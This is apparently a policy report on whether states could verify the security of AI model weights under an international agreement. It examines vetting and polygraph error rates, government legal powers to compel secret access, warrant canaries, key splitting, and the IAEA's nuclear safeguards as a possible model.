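With the low threshold, investigators would have to find eight spies among the 1,606 people who failed. With the high threshold, they would have only 41 people to investigate, but eight spies would keep their access. The share of spies among employees who passed would then be 0.08 percent, only slightly below the 0.10 percent among all employees before the test.

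Real polygraph tests probably do worse. The National Research Council examined 57 studies, all about specific incidents such as mock thefts, and judged that they almost certainly overstated accuracy in the field. Screening is harder because the examiner has to ask general questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets, and even an honest person may be unsure what counts. A trained spy may also be able to control the reactions the machine measures. Congress directed the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, to take the council's review into account in revising its polygraph programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

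The polygraph is only one part of vetting, and the other parts may work better. Doctors can follow an unreliable screening test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. It thought combining the polygraph with other methods should in theory help, but found no serious research on such combinations. So an auditor who asked what share of spies a full clearance process catches would probably get no well-founded answer.

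The false alarms would be more manageable at a single developer. If 200 people had access to the weights and one of them was a spy, the low threshold would flag about 32 innocent people and have an 80 percent chance of flagging the spy. A developer could investigate that many people thoroughly, though it might still clear the spy.

The National Research Council saw some value in polygraph screening, because people who believe the test works may confess or decide not to apply. But it warned that too much confidence in the results could lead officials to relax other precautions. A certificate that all of a developer's staff had passed vetting could lead a verifying state to do the same.

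### Loyal to whom?

American vetters check whether an applicant is loyal to the United States, and other governments presumably check for loyalty to their own countries. A foreign state verifying a laboratory's security has concerns beyond loyalty to the country doing the vetting.

| Where an employee might send the weights | Would the host's vetting look for this? |
|---|---|
| A state hostile to the host | Yes, this is its main purpose |
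| A close ally of the host | Probably less carefully |
| A rival company in the host state | Hardly, unless the employee has a record of theft |
| A secret project run by the host | No, a willingness to help could count in the employee's favour |

An engineer who would copy the weights for the host state's intelligence service if asked could still pass vetting with an excellent file. Stricter vetting might even make such a leak easier, because the remaining staff would be more likely to obey the request and less likely to disclose it.

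Vetting may also exclude the whistleblowers on whom Scher and Thiergart rely to expose a dishonest host. The host may regard an engineer who would report its violations to foreign inspectors as exactly the sort of person to screen out. The standard that Thiergart and colleagues drafted would require third-tier staff to report foreign contacts and would impose stricter duties on the tiers above. A treaty party that adopted such rules would have to exempt conversations with inspectors. An auditor could at least check that the written policy contained the exemption.

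The verifying state could ask to do the vetting itself or to veto individuals. The host would then have to give a foreign government the power to remove its best researchers, and the verifying state could use a veto to clear the way for an agent it had recruited.

### Evidence that does not depend on judging people

A host state could share totals instead of individual vetting files. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers tell their regulators how they check applicants for high-risk jobs, roughly how many people have each level of access and, where the law allows, how many they have flagged as a concern. Under the proposal, most of this would go only to regulators, since a malicious insider could exploit the details.

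The number of people with access is useful, and an auditor can check it against account records. The number flagged is far less informative, because a test can flag few people and still miss most of the spies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* treats a low number as reassuring if the vetting is thorough. But in the polygraph example, where the workforce includes ten spies, the high threshold flags 41 people and misses eight of the spies, while the low threshold flags 1,606 people.

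An auditor could measure vetting more directly by planting test cases. Volunteers would apply for jobs with a hidden problem, such as an undeclared payment from abroad, and the auditor would count how many the vetters caught. If they caught 16 out of 20, the estimated detection probability would be 80 percent, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent.

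Convincing false records usually require the host's help. A dishonest host could warn its vetters, and an honest one might still struggle to keep the test secret. The volunteers would also have the kinds of problem the auditors had thought of, whereas a foreign intelligence service would try to find a recruit with none. Planted cases would work better as a test of monitoring after hiring. The auditors could arrange for an employee to start opening files unrelated to their work, then see how long it took anyone to notice.

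Giving fewer people access also lowers the risk, and it doesn't require judging who is trustworthy, but developers find it hard to do. After the discovery of the recorder, Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says that the weights are not in that repository and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate ones with strict controls.

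More than a year earlier, City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* had reported that only staff formally admitted to a sensitive project could see or discuss it. Both accounts may be true, since a company can restrict access to a few projects and leave much else open. An auditor would therefore have to examine the actual permissions as well as the policy. City AM also reported that the restrictions had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

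A short access list also makes a two-person rule much more effective. Under that rule, nobody can copy or move the weights alone, so a thief needs an accomplice. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people for critical operations on the most sensitive models. Suppose again that each person has an independent 0.5 percent chance of working for a foreign service.

| People with access | Chance of at least one spy | Chance of at least two |
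|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 63% | 26% |

The rule cuts the risk by a factor of more than 30 with 12 people, but by little more than half with 200. These figures assume that the second person checks what the first is doing. But colleagues do each other favours, as one of Linwei Ding's did by scanning his badge at Google, and a busy engineer may approve a request without reading it.

The chances are also not independent if the host is behind the theft, because it can order both people to cooperate. To prevent this, the second person would have to answer to someone else, such as the international inspectorate. The verifying state would then not need to know whether the host's engineers were trustworthy, since none of them could move the weights without an outsider's consent. But the host would have to let a foreign official work beside its most valuable models, and would want to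 vet that official first.

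## Can anyone verify what a host government takes by law?

Governments can legally order developers in their territory to provide weights, source code or access to a model, and such orders often forbid the recipient from disclosing them. The government does not have to break in or recruit anyone, so there is no intruder or spy to detect.

### What the laws allow

| Power | What it can demand | Who approves it | Must the recipient keep it secret? |
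|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law, Article 7 | Support for state intelligence work | The article names nobody | Yes |
| UK: technical capability notice | The means to carry out warrants, which can include removing encryption | A minister and a senior judge | Yes |
| UK: national security notice | Steps a minister considers necessary for national security | A minister and a senior judge | Yes |
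| US: Section 702 | Help in collecting the communications of foreigners abroad | A court, once a year for the whole programme | Yes |
| US: national security letter | Customers' names and billing records, but not their messages | A senior FBI official | Usually |
| US: Defense Production Act | Priority for defence orders and control over supplies | The president | No general duty |

China's law has the widest wording. Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep its secrets. According to China Justice Observer, intelligence agencies may demand such help from any organisation. Article 8 of the *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (Lexis China, 2023) contains a similar duty.

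Lawyers disagree about how much the phrase "in accordance with the law" limits these duties. Huawei's lawyers told American regulators in 2018 that the law did not let agencies order manufacturers to plant back doors in their equipment. Critics reply that a Chinese court would be unlikely to stop an agency that read the law more broadly.

The British notices apply to telecommunications operators. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 defines these broadly enough to include many internet services, though it is unclear whether every AI developer would count. Section 253 lets the government demand technical help through "technical capability notices", and section 255 forbids recipients and their staff to disclose a notice's existence or contents.

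The American surveillance powers concern communications and customers. An agency could use them to learn what a foreigner had typed into a chatbot, but they are not an obvious way to obtain weights. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, is a likelier route, although whether a president could use it to demand weights is untested. President Biden invoked it in a 2023 order that made developers report how they protected the weights of their most powerful models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

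The laws alone don't show which powers are in force. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because a court had authorised another year of it in March. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the government was supposed to publish that ruling or a summary by 13 September and still hadn't in late October. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted Congress to renew the law soon, so that companies would not start refusing to comply.

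### The British order to Apple

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the UK's Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data that users anywhere in the world had protected with its strongest encryption. FIPR (2025), a British digital rights group, points out that companies may not reveal such an order even to the US Congress. Later that month Apple stopped offering the encryption to new users in the UK, and then challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

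The Home Office asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of a hearing secret, Computer Weekly reported. The tribunal publicly confirmed only that the case existed, and said its judgment did not indicate whether the press reports were accurate, according to iClarified. A later document in the case therefore relied on "assumed facts". It described an order covering all data that users store on iCloud, Apple's online storage service, not only the most strongly encrypted data, according to Computer Weekly.

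Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* describes a later Home Office order limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case. By August 2026 Apple had made a second complaint, according to Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group bringing its own challenge to the notices.

In late January 2025, Apple could not lawfully have told an inspector that a government had ordered it to provide access to its users' data. The order came from a foreign government, not from Apple's host government, the United States. Another country could likewise obtain an American developer's weights through the developer's office there, and the United States, unaware of this, could declare in good faith that nobody had taken them.

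### Pressure on AI developers in 2026

In the best-documented recent case, the American government wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude without the company's restrictions. Anthropic would not allow the military to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act if the company did not accept their terms by that Friday, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

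Anthropic held out, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology and Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In August a federal judge in California found the designation was unlawful retaliation, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider.

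The ultimatum became public within hours because people who knew about it talked to reporters. If Anthropic had agreed quietly, outsiders might never have heard of it.

Developers also give the government access by agreement. Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme in which developers let agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order does not specify whether agencies use the models on the developer's machines or receive a copy of the weights.

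The White House finished its detailed rules for testing AI models by early August but has not published them, and neither the government nor the companies have to reveal who takes part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it is also unclear whether the rules stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which could affect any foreign inspector who needed to test one.

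In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) suspects that developers have cooperated because resisting would be worse for them. She points to the June export order that made Anthropic suspend two of its models. A developer under that kind of pressure may hand over access without receiving a legal order.

A separate memorandum in June directed agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The American government openly intends to use its developers' best models, so a verifying state would mainly want to know which copies that government holds and what it does with them.

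These cases are American and British partly because journalists and courts in those countries can make such disputes public. They are not evidence that China's government asks less of its developers.

### Why inspectors would not find out

Suppose a host government orders a developer to copy its weights to a government data centre. The few employees who know may be committing a crime if they tell an inspector, and only the government, which is the party under inspection, can release them from their duty of silence. The logs will show an authorised administrator making an approved copy, much like a routine backup. Inspectors therefore have almost no chance of detecting the transfer, and a clean inspection gives the verifying state almost no evidence that the government hasn't taken the weights this way.

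Authorised access can still alarm staff who do not know about it. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built a program to search all incoming email at the request of American intelligence officials. Yahoo's security team reportedly found the program in 2015 and at first thought hackers had installed it. Yahoo called the report misleading. If Reuters was right, the company's detection worked, but Yahoo kept the explanation to itself and its customers learned nothing for more than a year.

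### Is it a breach at all?

A compromise is unauthorised access, so it matters who has the authority to allow access. Part 9 of the Investigatory Powers Act makes anything that a national security notice requires "lawful for all purposes". But that settles the question only in British law. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. Whether the host has broken an agreement on AI therefore depends on the agreement's wording.

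| What the agreement forbids | Does a secret government copy violate it? | What the verifying state needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring the weights to anyone | Yes | Whether any copy has left the developer |
| Letting outsiders steal the weights | No | How well the government guards its copy |
| Certain uses of AI by the state | Only if the state uses the copy in a forbidden way | What the state runs on its own machines |

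Governments would probably find a ban on theft by outsiders the easiest to accept, because each could keep using its own developers' models. But a thief could also steal a copy held by a ministry, and inspectors who visit only the developer will not see how the ministry protects it. The ban would also not be enough for the limits on use that Scher and Thiergart have in mind, which depend on knowing about every running copy.

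Verifying limits on use would require checks at military and intelligence sites, where governments are least willing to admit foreigners. One compromise would let governments hold copies as long as they declared each one. Inspectors might still miss an undeclared copy, but if it were discovered, the host government could not defend it as lawful access.

### Measures that only report on a government

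A warrant canary is a regular statement by a company that it has received no secret order. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer that it may have received one. This is meant to get around the ban on disclosing the order, since the company never mentions it.

In 2016 Reddit's transparency report omitted its warrant canary, a statement that the company had received no classified requests for user information. Its chief executive wrote, "I've been advised not to say anything one way or the other." Readers could guess that Reddit had received an order, but not what it covered. Canary Watch, a project that tracked such statements, closed the same year after finding that many changes were ambiguous, since companies sometimes reworded a canary or forgot to update it. Australia has made it an offence to disclose whether certain warrants concerning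 journalists exist.

An AI developer would need a warrant canary that covers only demands for model weights, because it would soon have to withdraw a more general canary after an ordinary demand for a user's records. Even the narrower canary would not cover weights that the developer handed over voluntarily.

Transparency reports give the number of demands a company has received. American companies may report national security demands only in ranges, such as 0 to 499, so a single order for weights would make no visible difference. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact figures, and an appeals court ruled against it in 2023.

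Neither canaries nor transparency reports stop a government from taking anything. At most, they make secret access more embarrassing.

### Measures that constrain a government

Moving data to a custodian abroad can put it beyond a government's legal reach. In 2022 TikTok, then wholly owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, began routing American users' data to servers run by the American company Oracle, which was also to inspect TikTok's source code. But American officials told a court that Oracle expected to need three years to review the two billion lines of code, and that they could not trust ByteDance to keep to the arrangement. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force a sale, and in January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American business, with Oracle as its security partner and ByteDance keeping just under 20 percent.

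Chinese officials cannot easily compel an American company on American soil, so Oracle's custody restricts them. But American officials can easily order Oracle to hand over the data. If Oracle held a Chinese developer's weights, the United States could demand them, which China would never accept. A custodian in a neutral country would avoid this problem only if that country could resist pressure from both governments.

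Custody is also inconvenient. Microsoft let a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary control access to customers' data in its German data centres, to keep the data from American authorities. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the service in 2018, saying that the service's isolation limited what it could offer, and closed it in 2021.

In 2020, in a case known as *Schrems II* after the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The judges examined what American law, including Section 702, permitted, so they did not need to know whether an American agency had read anyone's messages. They found that the law went beyond what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge surveillance in court. They also pointed out that a contract between two companies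 does not bind a government.

The ruling had some effect. In 2022 Biden set new limits on surveillance and created a body to review Europeans' complaints. The EU approved a new arrangement the following year, and a lower EU court upheld it in 2025. The United States had a reason to change its rules because it risked losing access to European data.

Inspectors under an AI agreement could use the same reasoning and ask whether a host's law allows its agencies to take weights in secret, instead of whether they have done so. Inspectors could often answer the legal question. China's law as written would fail this test, and the British notices might too. A state could pass by forbidding its agencies to demand weights or by requiring them to tell the inspectorate when they do. But a state can break its own law, and courts can interpret it in secret, as the unpublished Section 702 ruling shows.

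Splitting a key between countries does not depend on a government obeying the law. The developer encrypts the stored weights and divides the key into shares, and a set number of custodians must combine their shares to decrypt the weights. In the method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key for a two-person scheme is the point where a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each custodian gets a different point on the line. They need both points to draw the line and find the key, and a custodian with only one point learns nothing about where the line crosses the axis.

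Suppose two of five key shares are held in the host state, two in the verifying state and one in a neutral country. If any three shares unlock the weights, either state can open them by persuading the neutral custodian. If it takes four, neither state can open them without a custodian in the other, so either can lock the other out by refusing. Few hosts would give a rival that power over their most valuable models.

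ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, uses a similar scheme to protect the backup of a key that helps secure the address system. Seven people from different countries hold the shares, and restoring the backup requires five of them. That works for a backup nobody expects to need, but a developer uses its weights all day. While a model is running, ordinary hardware holds its weights unencrypted in memory, on machines the host government can seize.

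European data protection authorities met the same difficulty when advising companies on complying with *Schrems II*. They accepted encryption if the keys stayed in Europe, but could not think of an effective technical safeguard where a foreign provider had to process the data unencrypted. Split keys can therefore keep a government from opening backups and retired models, but protecting a model in use would require hardware that limits copying even by the people who control the building.

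## How does the IAEA certify an absence, and would its method work for AI?

Governments already rely on an official certificate that something has not happened, issued by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation that works with the United Nations. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to build nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. The IAEA calls these checks safeguards and publishes its conclusions every year in a Safeguards Statement.

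### "Declared" material and "all" material

For most states, the IAEA concludes only that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which leaves out anything the state may have hidden. For the rest, it draws the "broader conclusion" that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". A state can get this only if it has in force both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access.

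The figures for 2025 appear in El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the latest Statement:

| Conclusion for 2025 | Agreements in force | States |
|---|---|---|
| "All" material | Both, and the IAEA has finished its evaluation | 75 |
| "Declared" material only | Both, but the evaluation continues | 63 |
| "Declared" material only | Comprehensive agreement without an Additional Protocol | 32 |

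The broader conclusion rests on a search that found nothing, though the word "all" makes it sound like proof that a state has hidden nothing. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains that the agency must have found no indication that the state diverted declared material, secretly produced material at declared sites, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere else. "On this basis", the IAEA states as fact that all the material remained in peaceful use, and it does not publish an estimate of how likely that statement is to be wrong.

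The IAEA withholds conclusions when it cannot make the necessary checks. For 2025 it drew none for 11 states with little or no nuclear activity, whose outdated agreements suspend most of its rights to inspect. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), inspectors found nothing of concern in Ukraine, but the country did not get the broader conclusion because the war prevents them from checking some of its declared material. An honest state can therefore go without the conclusion through no fault of its own.

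### From a declaration to a conclusion

The state first gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the designs of its nuclear plants, then reports changes. Inspectors visit the plants, compare the operators' books with the state's reports, count and weigh items, and send samples to laboratories. They leave cameras and seals behind. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 on-site verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

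This work mostly tests correctness, meaning whether what the state declared is true. Completeness, meaning whether the state declared everything, is harder to test because inspectors have to look for things that aren't on any list.

Environmental sampling helps with both. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for uranium or plutonium particles as small as a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes (heavier and lighter forms of the same element) in a particle can show whether someone enriched the uranium, and how far. A plant that handles uranium sheds such particles, and cleaning rarely removes all of them.

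The Additional Protocol requires the state to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, relevant research and every building on a nuclear site. It also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond those they routinely inspect. They must usually give 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough for a building on a site they are already visiting.

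Analysts in Vienna add information that the state did not supply. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a database that twice a day collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software tags each item by country and estimates its relevance, and an analyst then keeps or discards it. The IAEA also buys satellite images (more than 2,800 in 2025) and accepts information from other states, some of it from their intelligence services.

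Each year the analysts assess whether everything they know about a state is consistent. For example, if a state declares no enrichment but imports pumps suited to enrichment plants, they would want to know why. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) explains that the agency must address every anomaly and find nothing that "in its judgement" would raise a concern before it can draw the broader conclusion. That conclusion therefore depends partly on experts deciding which inconsistencies matter.

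A state that has received the broader conclusion can qualify for a lighter inspection routine at its declared plants. In 2023 this applied to 70 states. The lighter routine saves money, but with fewer inspections, each later year without a detected violation is somewhat weaker evidence that those plants are compliant.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA has had to look for undeclared activities since 1991 because of what it missed in Iraq. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In November 1990 they correctly confirmed that its declared stock of highly enriched uranium was all there. But Iraqi scientists were working on a secret enrichment programme elsewhere on the site and at other sites, and the inspectors went only to the buildings Iraq had declared.

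After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and other governments gave them intelligence. That June, a team near Fallujah photographed a convoy carrying the huge magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

The IAEA already had the legal authority to check whether a state's declaration was complete. But it had concentrated on declared material and evaluated each site separately, so nobody was asking whether Iraq as a whole might be hiding something. In 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol to give inspectors better tools to answer that question.

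An agreement on AI could easily repeat this mistake. Inspectors who visited only a developer's declared data centre and found the weights in place would be in much the same position as the inspectors at Tuwaitha.

### South Africa's completeness inquiry

South Africa was the IAEA's first big test after Iraq. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that October. It had been enriching uranium outside safeguards since the 1970s, so the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether the declaration was complete. Inspectors began work in November 1991 and reported their main findings in September 1993.

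The IAEA's inspectors used operating records to reconstruct how much the South African enrichment plant had produced. All the uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, that entered the plant should have left it in a product or in waste, so the inspectors could compare what the plant had taken in with what South Africa still had. They also interviewed former staff and visited sites that South Africa had not declared, after the government offered to let them go almost anywhere.

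In March 1993, sixteen months into the inquiry, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT. The inspectors had already reported that they had no evidence of a gap in the list of material, and there turned out to be none. South Africa had melted down the uranium from the bombs and included it in the declaration without mentioning what it had been used for.

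The IAEA then brought in weapons specialists, who checked how the uranium had moved between South Africa's weapons makers and its atomic energy agency. They also watched South Africa disable two shafts it had drilled in the Kalahari Desert for nuclear tests. The inspectors found that the uranium accounts agreed within the limits of the old measurements, and concluded that it was reasonable to regard the declaration as complete.

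South Africa was close to the best case for a completeness inquiry. The government had given up its bombs and wanted the world to believe it, and physics limited how much uranium the plant could have produced. The main inquiry still took nearly two years. The broader conclusion came at least nine years after that, because South Africa's Additional Protocol did not enter into force until 2002.

Inspectors who tried to account for an AI developer's past in the same way would have no physical balance to check. They could use a data centre's electricity bills to estimate how much training it had done, but not how many copies of the finished model somebody had made.

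### States that did not cooperate

Iran kept its enrichment work secret for much longer. An exile group exposed Iran's plant at Natanz in August 2002, and in November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had been developing enrichment centrifuges for 18 years. Throughout that time, inspectors had been checking the nuclear material Iran declared.

In May 2025 the IAEA (2025) was still investigating three more places, which it believed had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It complained that Iran had cleaned up sites before inspectors could examine them. Iran demolished most of the buildings at one of the sites, Varamin, in 2004, but inspectors sampling it in 2020 still found particles of processed uranium.

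The inspectors could not force Iran to explain the particles. In February 2026, eight months after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026).

Syria's case shows how long such a dispute can last. Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, and in 2011 the IAEA judged that the building had very probably been an undeclared reactor. In its Statement for 2023, the IAEA reported no new information that would change this assessment. The questions were settled only in 2026, with the cooperation of the government that replaced the Assad regime, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس بین‌المللی انرژی اتمی*.

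In such cases, a comprehensive agreement allows the IAEA to request a special inspection of a place outside the normal routine. It has done so only twice. In 1992, Romania's new government invited it to look into an experiment carried out under the old regime, and in 1993, North Korea refused the request.

The IAEA made its request to North Korea because the country's declaration was incorrect. North Korea had said it separated plutonium from spent fuel once, but samples showed it had done so at least three times, which suggested it had more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea kept the waste from this work, the country announced it would leave the NPT.

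The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) that states hold back when the suspect has a powerful ally. They suggest that an AI treaty should trigger inspections automatically when monitoring shows unusual computing activity. That could catch a hidden training run, but a thief copying a file might cause no unusual activity.

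None of these countries had the broader conclusion when it was hiding its activities, and no state is publicly known to have run a secret weapons programme while it had the conclusion. This record is only limited evidence that the method works. The states that had the conclusion in 2023 include Andorra, Monaco and the Holy See, which nobody suspected of seeking a bomb. Germany and Japan are better tests because both have had large nuclear industries, but both have also had strong political reasons not to build one.

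The Additional Protocol has uncovered secrets, though. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier without telling the IAEA. South Korea received the broader conclusion after an investigation.

### Accounting for plutonium

Safeguards on declared material depend heavily on bookkeeping. For each accounting period, inspectors calculate:

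material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is almost never exactly zero, because scales and chemical tests are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors must decide whether a gap is too large to be measurement error.

Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the annual balance for a plant of that size had a standard error of 1 percent, or 80 kg, inspectors could keep false alarms to 5 percent by raising an alarm only when more than about 132 kg seemed to be missing (1.645 × 80). They would then have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss only if it was at least 263 kg.

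The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If that much were missing, the annual balance would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when nothing was missing. It would reliably detect only a loss about 33 times as large.

More frequent checks make a sudden theft easier to detect. A monthly balance with the same percentage error would reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg. But a steady theft of less than a kilogram a month would still be hard to distinguish from measurement error, which is one reason the IAEA also monitors large plants with cameras and instruments.

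In practice, plutonium accounts can have large gaps without any theft. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant had produced 206 kg (about 25 bombs' worth) less plutonium than expected over 25 years. Japan attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of the plutonium in the spent fuel.

A thief can also exploit the allowance for error. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium over several months. He knew the plant wrote off a small percentage as normal losses, so he took a little at a time and stayed within that allowance. The plant never noticed, and police caught him by chance when they arrested him along with acquaintances who had stolen batteries.

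### Weights and chips

The same calculation applied to a model's weights would balance even after a theft, however good the instruments, because the thief leaves the original in place. Inspectors could check that the declaration was correct by comparing each declared copy with a digital fingerprint of the original, but this would not show that the declaration was complete.

| What inspectors look for | Nuclear material | A stolen copy of the weights |
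|---|---|---|
| Something missing | Yes, if the loss exceeds the measurement error | No, the original is still there |
| Traces where it has been | Particles that can last for decades | Logs that an intruder can erase and companies often delete within months |
| The facilities needed to make it | Mines, reactors, and enrichment or reprocessing plants | None, because the developer has already trained the model |
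| The facilities needed to use it | Workshops that handle metal and explosives | As few as 16 advanced chips |

The size of an item also affects how easily inspectors can verify that it hasn't left a site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned missile. The method worked because a missile is too big to carry out in a pocket, but a drive that holds two terabytes of model weights fits in one.

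The analogy is much better for AI training chips, because a large training site is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the building and its cooling equipment, and trade records may reveal the chips. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* examines ten ways of detecting unauthorised training or unauthorised data centres, some of which need little or no help from the suspected state. An international agency could combine such evidence much as the IAEA does, and might eventually be able to conclude that it had found no sign of an undeclared large training site.

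Even that conclusion would be limited by measurement error. Suppose a declared site has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and inspectors can account for its computing to within 1 percent. They could still miss the equivalent of 1,000 chips. At a typical 40 percent of their maximum speed, 1,000 chips could carry out 10²⁴ operations in about a month, which is the limit above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs. It is also more than 60 times as many chips as a thief might need to run a stolen model.

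The IAEA checks completeness in states that have given up nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have not, and they let the agency check only selected civilian facilities. Its conclusions for them cover the material at those facilities and allow for withdrawals permitted by their agreements. The IAEA has therefore never tried to certify, for either country, the kind of absence that an AI agreement would require of both.

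Inspectors would also need to keep up with the technology. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. They put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Krawec's 24 tools

Krawec has made the most detailed comparison of the two fields. She lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an equivalent of each in AI. She sorts the tools by whether their information comes from the state, the IAEA's own activities, or other sources such as the press. She rates how feasible each AI equivalent would be, considering the technology, institutions, politics and time involved.

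The three tools that she discusses at length show what such equivalents would be good for:

| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Krawec's rating | Use against theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of news, papers, leaks and chip shipments | High | Could record a theft that has become public |
| Voluntary reports by states | Developers publish incidents, audits and test results | Medium | Could include a theft that the developer has noticed |
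| Inventory of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low | Shows where copies could be stored, but not whether anyone has made one |

None of the three would detect a theft that the developer had missed. Krawec was studying a different question, how to verify what developers and states are doing with AI, and she looked for equivalents in model development and computing hardware. Her comparison therefore does not show how to certify that weights are still secure. Her hardware inventory, the tool closest to the IAEA's material accounts, covers the storage devices in a data centre but not the files on them.

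Her main general recommendation is to compare information from independent sources, as the IAEA does. This would make cheating harder, because a dishonest host would have to keep its declarations, electricity use and chip purchases consistent with one another. It would do much less to reveal a theft, because an honest host's records would still be consistent after it had been robbed.

### Safeguards are for cheats, not thieves

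Under a comprehensive agreement, the "exclusive purpose" of IAEA safeguards is to verify that the state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. The state's nuclear material accounts may still reveal a large theft, since the material is missing whoever took it. But inspectors do not assess whether a plant's guards and locks could keep thieves out.

States treat protecting nuclear material from theft as their own responsibility. An international convention obliges its members to protect the material, and the IAEA will send experts to review a country's security if the government invites them. The experts report to the government, which decides how much to publish. The agency also keeps a database of lost and stolen material, with more than 4,000 incidents since 1993, but states contribute to it voluntarily. So even for plutonium, governments have never agreed to let an international inspectorate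 certify their security against theft. A state verifying AI developers' security would want that kind of certification.

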